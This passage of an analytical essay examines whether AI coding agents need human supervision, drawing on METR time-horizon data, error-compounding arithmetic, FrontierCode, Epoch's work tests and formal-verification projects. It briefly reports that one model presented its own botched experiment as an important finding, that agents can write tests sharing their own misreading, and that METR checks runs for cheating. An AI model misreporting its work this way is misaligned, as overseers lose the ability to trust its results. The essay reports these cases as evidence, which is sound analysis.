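The heaviest known use is inside OpenAI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), written by OpenAI employees and academics under contract to the company, measured how long Codex turns ran each day. On 11 June 2026, the total was 2.5 hours for the median OpenAI employee and about 71 hours at the 99th percentile, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock. These totals include pauses of up to 30 minutes, so some of the time was probably spent waiting.

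In the week before that date, 28.6% of the OpenAI employees who used Codex had at least five agents working at the same time at some point. Outside the company, about two thirds of users never ran two at once. A person probably couldn't follow five agents step by step, so these employees were presumably checking on them occasionally or judging the results. Johnston and colleagues stress that OpenAI isn't a typical workplace, since its staff have no usage limits and know the tools well.

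By September, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this figure counts running time and doesn't measure results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents rarely did high-level planning.

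### What session records leave out

Non-interactive use would be the strongest evidence against the claim, but the records cover it least well. Anthropic's June report covers only interactive sessions, though it says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues excluded turns that ran as part of a batch script. A tool that starts on a timer and works through the night might not appear in either dataset. Anthropic's API sample includes such tools, but only as isolated actions.

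Session logs also miss much of what people do after a session ends, such as a programmer reading the changes in her editor or a colleague reviewing the pull request. Baumann and colleagues captured more of this by linking sessions to committed code. About 59% of the code that agents produced reached a commit, and developers discarded another 30%. Developers were clearly choosing what to keep, though someone can discard a failed attempt without reading it. When the agent wrote virtually all the committed code, 65% survived, which Baumann and colleagues say could mean either better code or less scrutiny.

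Attention is just as hard to detect while the tool is working. Jellyfish classed a turn as having low supervision if a person was active for at most 30% of it. By that measure, 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. But two minutes of typing takes up most of a three-minute turn and very little of a 94-minute one, so long turns would tend to score low however carefully people supervised them. A developer who watched the screen for all 94 minutes and saw no reason to step in would look the same in these records as one who had left the computer.

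## Whether errors accumulate when nobody is checking

A developer who leaves a coding agent running for an hour and a half relies on it to avoid serious mistakes or to repair the ones it makes. According to a common argument, it can't do either for long, because each step might go wrong and a mistake spoils the steps that depend on it. A long enough task would therefore almost certainly fail unless a person intervened.

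If a tool gets each step right with probability p, and all n steps have to be right, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 500-step task 0.7% of the time. These lengths are realistic, since a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Speaking of agents in general, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave the example of a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps, which he said "compounds like compound interest". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, applied the remark to coding and concluded that only a change of paradigm would make such tools dependable.

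Some early evidence pointed the same way. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

### Errors that the tool repairs

The formula assumes that neither people nor the tool itself will fix the tool's mistakes. Marcus had some reason to assume this. His essay quotes a news report on a Microsoft debugging study, which said that models tended to write buggy code and generally couldn't fix it. But a coding agent works in a loop, which gives it a chance to fix its mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's measure of task length, attributed the models' progress partly to their being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

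Suppose the tool still makes a mistake in 1% of steps, but catches and fixes 90% of its mistakes before they do harm. The rate of lasting errors falls to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing 500 steps rises from 0.7% to about 61%.

| Lasting errors per step | 100 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
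| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 61% |

At a 1% error rate over Hassabis's 5,000 steps, a tool that fixes nine mistakes in ten would still almost always fail, while one that fixes 99 in 100 would usually succeed. The error rate is therefore of little use for predicting success unless we also know how many errors go uncorrected.

Good tests can make that share very small. In a Hacker News discussion of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Willison said he gave Codex an existing set of 9,200 tests and had it translate a web page parser from Python into JavaScript. The agent worked for over four hours and solved the problem by what he called brute force. That approach involves many wrong attempts, and the tests kept them from accumulating.

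This version of the arithmetic is also too simple, because it treats each mistake, and each chance of catching it, as independent of the others. Suppose the model misreads the empty-search request and writes code that returns 1 instead of 0, then writes a test based on the same misreading that expects 1. The test passes, so the tool's chance of catching this mistake is close to zero, however good it is at fixing failed tests.

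Shared causes can also make the overall success rate better than the formula predicts. At one lasting error per 1,000 steps, a 500-step task contains half an error on average. If the errors are scattered at random, 61% of tasks have none. If they come in groups of five, each group caused by one misunderstanding, about 90% of tasks have none, because the same number of errors falls on fewer tasks. But rerunning a failed task then helps much less, because a tool that misreads the request will probably misread it on every attempt. With independent errors, a tool that succeeds 61% of the time would succeed at least once in three attempts 94% of the time.

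Some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be repaired even when the tool detects them. The error rate may also rise during a long session, since the harness can drop early instructions when it shortens the conversation. We therefore can't determine from the arithmetic alone whether long tasks fail, and have to test the tools on long tasks and count the failures.

### What METR's time horizon measures

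METR has done this since 2025. By early 2026 its collection had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which took people from a few seconds to about 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to make timed attempts at the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks without reliable times, METR uses an estimate.

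An agent then attempts each task several times with nobody helping it, and a program scores the result. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve gives 80%.

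METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

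The results still bear directly on the claim that coding tools fail without supervision, because nobody supervised these runs. In every successful run, the tool worked alone after someone had given it clear instructions. The useful question is how often tools succeed this way, and on how long a task.

A task isn't necessarily safe to hand over just because it is shorter than a model's 50% time horizon. In a list of common misreadings published by METR, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly if mistakes are serious and hard to detect.

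### Whether the failure rate is constant

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's results, which applies the compounding argument to minutes instead of steps. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

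In Ord's model, the success rate on a task of length t is (1/2)^(t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. The rate is 80% when t is 0.32 times h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

METR's published figures show a wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons than Ord's model predicts. In the original paper, the 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of the 50% horizons. LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon. Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, compared with the almost four hours that Ord's model predicts.

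Ord's model assumes a constant failure rate. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 has more failures on short tasks than that model predicts, and fewer on long ones. The extra failures on short tasks make the results worse than predicted for someone who needs dependability, but they don't mean that errors accumulate faster. At 24 hours, twice the horizon, Ord's model gives a 25% chance of success and METR's curve gives about 40%.

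Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from the choice of curve. METR (2026) reviewed its own modelling in March and found that the results were very sensitive to occasional failures on very easy tasks, which flatten the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both extremes held at once for Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon would be about a quarter of its 50% horizon, not far from the third that Ord's constant rate predicts. One of these alternatives, a Weibull curve, includes Ord's constant rate as a special case and predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as METR's own curve. The gap between the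 horizons therefore doesn't show whether Ord is right.

Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt at such a task had an even chance of success, six attempts would all end the same way only about 3% of the time.

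Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. If the attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been unanimous (all successes or all failures), but 83% were.

So whether a model succeeds depends a good deal on the particular task, not only on how long the task takes a person. This rules out a single failure rate that applies to everything a model does. Errors could still compound within a task, because some tasks may have a higher failure rate per step than others.

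Nguyen and Fithian's main result raises another problem for a constant failure rate. They dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and estimated the relationship from the data instead. Difficulty rose roughly as METR assumed over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. If the failure rate were constant, a model that completes half of two-minute tasks would complete about one in 33,000 half-hour tasks, but in METR's data the two-minute and half-hour tasks were about equally hard.

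OpenAI's estimates for its own researchers' work are consistent with this. If failures accumulated at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so October's 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks would fall to 21% for tasks twice as long. The estimate for those longer tasks was 35%. Researchers may choose their longer tasks more carefully, so this is only suggestive.

Someone supervising an agent should check on it at regular intervals if mistakes build up steadily. If the outcome depends mostly on the task, she may do more good at the start, by choosing what to hand over and making the request clear.

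### The November 2026 update

By spring 2026, METR's tasks were too short for the models. No task was longer than 30 hours and few were close to that, so METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the estimate literally, but still concluded that forecasts she had made less than two months earlier were too conservative.

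On 20 November METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old collection. It also adds more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgement, on which the models did worse. The exponential trend continued. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The week is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline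 figure.

That is faster than the long-run trend. When it enlarged its task collection in January, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, or about six and a half months. Journalists who reported that the original chart showed a doubling every four months confused the long-run trend with the faster recent one. The newer figures are at least consistent with each other, since going from 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings, or about six months at the new rate.

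Measurements are less precise for longer tasks because few people will spend weeks on a timed test task, so METR has to rely more on estimates of how long such tasks take. In its March review, METR compared earlier estimates with measured times and concluded that 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length. A task labelled as one week could easily take two days or three weeks. The review also noted that when estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, which raises the horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowered those horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

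### How well the horizons stand up

The growth in horizons is much more certain than the horizon of any particular model. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's. Their estimates differed most from METR's for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. Task difficulty barely rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so they argue that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

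Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours, which affects how people should read the new, longer horizons. If there is another flat stretch between, say, one week and one month, a small improvement in a model could produce a dramatic jump on the chart. If difficulty rises steeply there, real progress would look like a stall. Their analysis used the old tasks, so it can't show which of these applies to the November results.

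METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exact, although it may be based on a few attempts or a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, because a task that some professionals fail is probably longer than the successful times suggest.

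If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and growth would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias because only METR has the data.

METR's estimates also depend on which tasks it includes. When METR removed the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available in its March review, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks. METR attributed the drop to a few optimisation problems at which the model happened to be very good.

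None of these corrections comes close to reversing the result. METR estimated GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes, and the latest models' horizon is about a week. Even if the newest figure were five times too high, agents with no human help would still succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person a full working day.

### The cost of each further nine

Most software needs a tool that works more than half the time. In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, the programmer and trainer Jason Gorman makes reliability the main objection to unsupervised coding (Gorman, 2026). Going from 90% to 99% reliability means removing nine out of every ten remaining failures, which Gorman says is as hard as getting to 90% was. Going from 99% to 99.9% is as hard again. Engineers call these steps "nines". People therefore overestimate progress when they assume that a 90% reliable tool is nine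 tenths of the way there.

Gorman's version of the compounding argument already allows for repair, because its per-step success rate counts errors that are caught as well as steps the model gets right. Even at 99.9% per step, which Gorman considers better than the vast majority of development teams have ever achieved, a 500-step task would have a 39% chance of failure. Quality checks good enough to raise the rate further would probably cost more than the extra autonomy is worth, so Gorman expects the most economical arrangement to have a human "very much still in the loop".

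If each extra nine of reliability takes the same effort as the last, however, reliability isn't much of a wall. At 90% reliability per step, a tool has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% the figure is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693, so each nine makes the feasible task about ten times longer. Steady effort would therefore make task lengths grow exponentially, as they do in METR's chart. Gorman also writes that effort rises exponentially towards infinity as reliability approaches 100%. That would be a wall, but it is a much stronger claim than that each nine takes the same effort.

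If errors occur at a constant rate, each tenfold increase in METR's time horizon adds one nine of reliability. That takes 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the November rate and nearly two years at the long-run rate. The trend so far shows no sign that each nine takes longer than the last. But spending on AI has grown enormously over the same period, so each nine may cost far more than the last even if it takes the same time.

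The trend is also little evidence about the reliability Gorman has in mind, because it describes success rates of 50% and 80%. METR expects horizons at higher rates to follow a similar trend, since the two it measures have done so, but it can't check. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, nearly all without faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. So there is no good evidence on whether reliability of 99% or more is getting easier to achieve.

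Figures from ordinary work are closer to Gorman's view. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam's ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, against 26.7 hours on an extrapolation of METR's chart. Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation, which was reconstructed from a different index of AI ability and not measured by METR. The last 80% horizon in METR's March review was a little over an hour, which is still much longer than 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did.

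The OpenAI figures are also hard to explain by accumulation. If the failure rate were constant over time, an agent that completes 80% of 12-minute tasks would complete only about 4% of three-hour ones, yet OpenAI estimated 46% for tasks of two to four hours. Its agents seem to fail at a fair number of short jobs for reasons mostly unrelated to length, such as missing information or an unclear request. Cutting the error rate per step tenfold wouldn't fix those failures, but a person answering a question might.

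Gorman may therefore be right to expect a human in the loop for now, though the compounding of small errors isn't the best reason. A reviewer who reads every step is another quality check with its own error rate, and Gorman says most teams fall short of 99.9%. The reviewer helps most when the tests and the model are wrong in the same way. In the empty-search example, the reviewer knows that the program should return 0, and rerunning a test that expects 1 would never have shown this.

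## Tasks that tests can check and tasks that need judgement

That reviewer helps because she knows what the program is for. Many people who think coding tools need supervision base their argument on this kind of knowledge, so it would still apply to a model that never made a careless mistake. Software is only good if it does what people want. A request leaves out much of what they want, and tests capture only part of it, so a change can pass every test and still be wrong. Someone therefore has to judge the result, and those who favor supervision conclude that it has to be a person.

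Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Position*, express part of this in symbols. They write z_H for what the user wants and q_H for the instruction she types. The agent reads q_H in the context of the project and forms its own version of the task, z_C. "Task alignment" is then the similarity between the two versions:

G = sim(z_H, z_C)

An agent can carry out z_C perfectly and still fail the user if z_C is the wrong task. Any tests it writes will share the misreading, so Wang and colleagues say the user now has to check the tests as well as the code. Their formula is hard to use. They suggest that people could write down z_H for each task, but a user who could write down everything she wanted could give the agent that description.

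Requests and tests clearly leave things out, but it is much less certain that a person must therefore judge the result. She might instead supply her judgement before the work starts, through better tests or a fuller specification, or another model might be able to judge the result.

### A fix that passes every test

Suppose the tool fixes the empty-search crash with two lines in the search function and adds a test. All 17 tests pass, and the programmer opens a pull request. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept into the codebase, rejects it.

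The maintainer points out that a second command, which searches archived items, crashes on an empty query in the same way. The request didn't mention that command, and no test covers it. The project also has a function that prints messages in the user's language, but the fix prints its message in English. The new test checks only that the program doesn't crash, so it would still pass if someone later changed the return code from 0 to 1.

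This maintainer is invented, but each complaint matches something in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a coding benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes Devin. *FrontierCode 2.0* lists reusing existing code and writing tests that catch real bugs among users' unstated expectations. Its criteria for "thoroughness" include fixing every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one.

A test could have caught the archive crash if anyone had thought to write it. To catch the weak test, someone would have to break the code on purpose and see whether the test failed. Other objections are harder to turn into tests. The maintainer might want a single check that covers both commands, because two copies would be harder to maintain. Wang and colleagues found that when agents solved problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, their patches were consistently longer than the reference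 patches. The extra code passes the tests, but somebody has to read it and keep it working. The researchers tested models from around the end of 2025, so newer ones may write shorter patches.

### Proofs that nobody could read

The best evidence against a general need for supervision comes from formal verification. A formal proof can cover every possible input, whereas a test runs a program only on particular inputs. A small program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof, and if an AI model makes up a step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) wrote that he would much rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

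In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published proofs on a scale that no team of people could have managed. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, adds that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which means feeding software many generated inputs to see whether any make it fail.

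The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Anthropic automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that the programs wouldn't crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. Reading the proofs at one line per second, eight hours a day and five days a week, would take about 24 years. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

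People still decided what to prove. The fuzz tests already existed, and Anthropic and Theorem chose the libraries and the property. The property is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer built into the code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees cover 239 specified entry points and assume a particular model of the processor and operating system.

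A proof of this kind for both search commands would have ruled out the archive crash, but not an error code of 1, a message in the wrong language or a search that returned the wrong items. Almost everyone wants almost every program not to crash, so Anthropic could apply the same standard to 123 libraries without asking what each one was for. That standard does not include requirements specific to one program, which have to come from another source.

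Google DeepMind attempted this harder kind of proof for the software behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved properties such as forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read older messages. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications. A team of other agents then worked on the proofs autonomously, and the system accepted a proof only if the checker confirmed it against the approved specification.

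The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions that people have to trust, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. A mistake in the specifications or definitions could make the proofs misleading, but they are short enough for experts to read. The role of people has also changed quickly. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Claude Code was new, reported that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager". DeepMind's proving agents no longer needed one, though the agent that wrote the specifications did.

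### When the specification is wrong

Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the specification has become the hard part now that proofs are easy to produce. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they benefit if companies think proofs need experts. Even so, their examples are convincing.

In one example, researchers gave a model a false step to translate into formal language: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model's translation required x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Since anything follows from an impossible assumption, the false step became provable. The checker would have been right to accept the proof, but the proof would not have shown whether the original step was correct.

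A model can also describe the wrong program. When researchers asked Claude for a formal specification of how Etcd, a database, keeps its copies in agreement, it essentially reproduced the specification from the paper that introduced the underlying method. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In the same benchmark, specifications from leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on whether they matched the real code.

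These problems affect the 123 libraries less than they would most software. Claude proved properties of the compiled code, so it didn't have to describe the program first, and the specifications came from existing tests. An error in the model of the processor could still undermine the proofs.

Even a flawed specification can help find bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal version of one of Anthropic's programs. A couple of short prompts produced 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and object only to concluding that the program is now correct.

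### A compiler built without approval prompts

The proofs concern software that mostly existed already. The best-documented case of agents building a large program from scratch is a C compiler, which translates C programs into processor instructions. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026).

Carlini ran 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel for two weeks. When a copy finished a task, the harness restarted it and it chose another, and no one approved the individual steps. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost about $20,000, the copies wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines. It could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried.

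Carlini contributed a great deal in other ways. He chose the task, collected high-quality test suites, watched for Claude's mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. He wrote that the tests had to be nearly perfect because Claude would otherwise solve the wrong problem. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all got stuck on the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. He had GCC, an established compiler, compile a random selection of the kernel's files so each agent could look for errors in a different part of the kernel.

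Morris calls this working on the loop. It suits compilers unusually well because C has a written standard, decades of tests and several good compilers to compare results with, none of which exist for a company's new booking system.

The compiler's weaknesses were mostly in things that the tests did not measure. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those compiled by GCC, even with GCC's optimisations turned off, and Carlini thought the compiler's own code fell well short of an expert's. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Newer models might do better, but the project shows that agents can write a large, working program without step-by-step supervision when someone has made success easy to check.

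### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

FrontierCode 2.0, by contrast, tests agents on informal requests where they have to work out the rest. More than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task, using projects they maintain. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain that some grading criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed any of them. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all gets a weighted score on all the criteria.

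When Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are average marks, not the share of changes a maintainer would merge. An acceptable solution can score less than full marks, so the share of solutions that pass every blocker must be at least as high as the average score. If acceptable solutions earn 90% of the marks on average, for example, a score of 49.1% implies that about 55% of solutions pass.

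Even so, a team that merged every change unread would probably accept many that a careful maintainer would have blocked. This is the strongest evidence within programming for the judgement argument, because the requirements these changes miss are ordinary ones that experienced contributors pick up from a project. Cognition itself writes that models' failure to infer intent and respect unstated constraints is "forcing human intervention".

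However, the standard may be higher than the one maintainers apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found problems in the originals. In one case, an agent found a security vulnerability in code the project had already accepted. Many human contributors might therefore also fail the test, but Cognition gives no human score for comparison.

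The results also suggest that much of this judgement is a skill that models have to different degrees. On the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 47.5%. On version 2.0, which gives more weight to thoroughness, Opus lost 9 points and Gemini lost 21. If only a person could infer what a request leaves out, the two losses should have been closer.

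### Work without an answer key

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on work that is harder to check than code, using tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, marked the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues call this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

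A result can look finished and still need a knowledgeable reader. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked whether the experiment had run and produced a report would have missed this error.

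The second round, in November, gave similar results. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. But Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, while the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. If the rounds are comparable, Anthropic's leading model gained 17 points in a month and OpenAI's did not improve.

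Epoch's choice of tasks makes total failure more likely. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that work. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models master, the models will always fail most of those that remain. The October models also did better at clearly defined work such as coding than at tasks that depend on taste or judgement, so the averages probably understate how well they program.

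METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the update's judgement tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the evaluations and reportedly considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

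This fits Epoch's findings, but "useful" is a vague standard, especially in a second-hand account. An evaluation that falls short of it might be worthless, or it might be a decent draft that needs a day's work. Few professional programmers could design an evaluation that METR would want to use, so the result is better evidence that AI research still needs human judgement than that routine bug fixes do.

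In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. A plausible reason is that in reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results, which is much easier when a computer can recognise them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

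Hong and colleagues don't address Kapoor's paper, but they suggest a reply to it. They expect people to hand over tasks one by one as models reach human quality on each. Both views could be right, because models can get better at open-ended work while improving even faster at verifiable work. The gap would then widen, but fewer tasks would need a person. For someone deciding whether to review an agent's work, how far the agent falls short of an acceptable result matters more than how far it trails its own performance in mathematics.

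A task that needs judgement can also become one that tests can partly check. Before FrontierCode, whether a maintainer would accept a change was a matter of opinion. Lu and colleagues expressed much of that opinion as blockers, rubrics and tests, which developers could in principle use for training as well as grading.

### Whether the judge has to be a person

A second model can already do some of the maintainer's job. Logic bugs break an implicit rule about how software should work, and automated tools rarely detect them because nothing crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to look for them and found that the simplest worked best. A model could find the crash in the archive command in much the same way, by searching for other code that handles queries, because the repository contains all the information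 it needs.

Models are less reliable when they judge how good something is. In Epoch's November tests, they preferred their own output to better work by people. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which model judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications that models had written. A reviewer that catches three quarters of the faults is still useful, and some human reviewers may do no better. But if the reviewing model has the same preferences as the model that did the work, it is a poor substitute for a person who disagrees with those preferences.

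A reviewer can't find a preference that isn't recorded anywhere, such as whether an empty search should list every item or print a message. The tool has to ask the user or guess. Wang and colleagues describe a "clarification spiral", in which a model starts work on wrong assumptions, the user rejects the result and adds a requirement, and the model then misinterprets something else. Asking a question at the start would often prevent this, provided that the tool can detect what information is missing.

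A tool that asks such a question has a human in the loop for that decision. But a skilled programmer would have to ask it too, so asking isn't evidence that the tool is less capable than a person or that someone should watch it work.

A detailed specification can replace many of these questions. Cognition says that models have become very good at following long, careful instructions. Its example is a task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the command-line benchmark, whose instructions range from the required speed to how the program should treat the values 1 and True. But writing that much detail takes time. FrontierCode's developers spent over 40 hours on each task, which would be far too long for a two-line fix that a colleague could review in five minutes. That effort makes more sense when the same standard will apply to thousands of changes, as with the rule that libraries shouldn't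 crash.

Some requirements don't exist until a person sees the result. The programmer may ask for a message, try the program and realise that she would rather see her recent searches. The tool has done what she asked, and she is using the finished program to decide what to ask for next. Wang and colleagues expect people to remain involved partly for this reason, and argue that it has little to do with immature models.

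## How the definition changes claims about capability

Public judgments of coding tools also depend on what people expected. Some people use "agent" to mean a worker they could hire and leave unsupervised, while others mean a model that uses tools in a loop. In 2025 the two groups announced opposite conclusions about much the same products.

### Whether agents arrived in 2025

In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, Marcus (2025) treated an agent as a worker that should ultimately do any mental work you might ask a person to do for you, including booking travel and maintaining whole software systems. On 1 January he had predicted that agents would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases", and with five months of the year left he thought he had been right. He cited a test of basic account tracking in which errors tended to compound, and a Carnegie Mellon benchmark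 with failure rates of 70% on some tasks. Little of his evidence concerned programming, and most of that was complaints that coding agents produced repetitive code that was hard to debug.

Andrej Karpathy took a similar view in October. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an agent should be "almost like an employee or an intern", and that people don't give such jobs to Claude or Codex because "they just don't work". He said, for example, that the tools couldn't remember what someone had told them, and he expected it to take about a decade to solve all their problems. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, agreed that agents of that kind weren't coming in 2025, but replied that coding agents that are really good at running tools in a loop "are here already".

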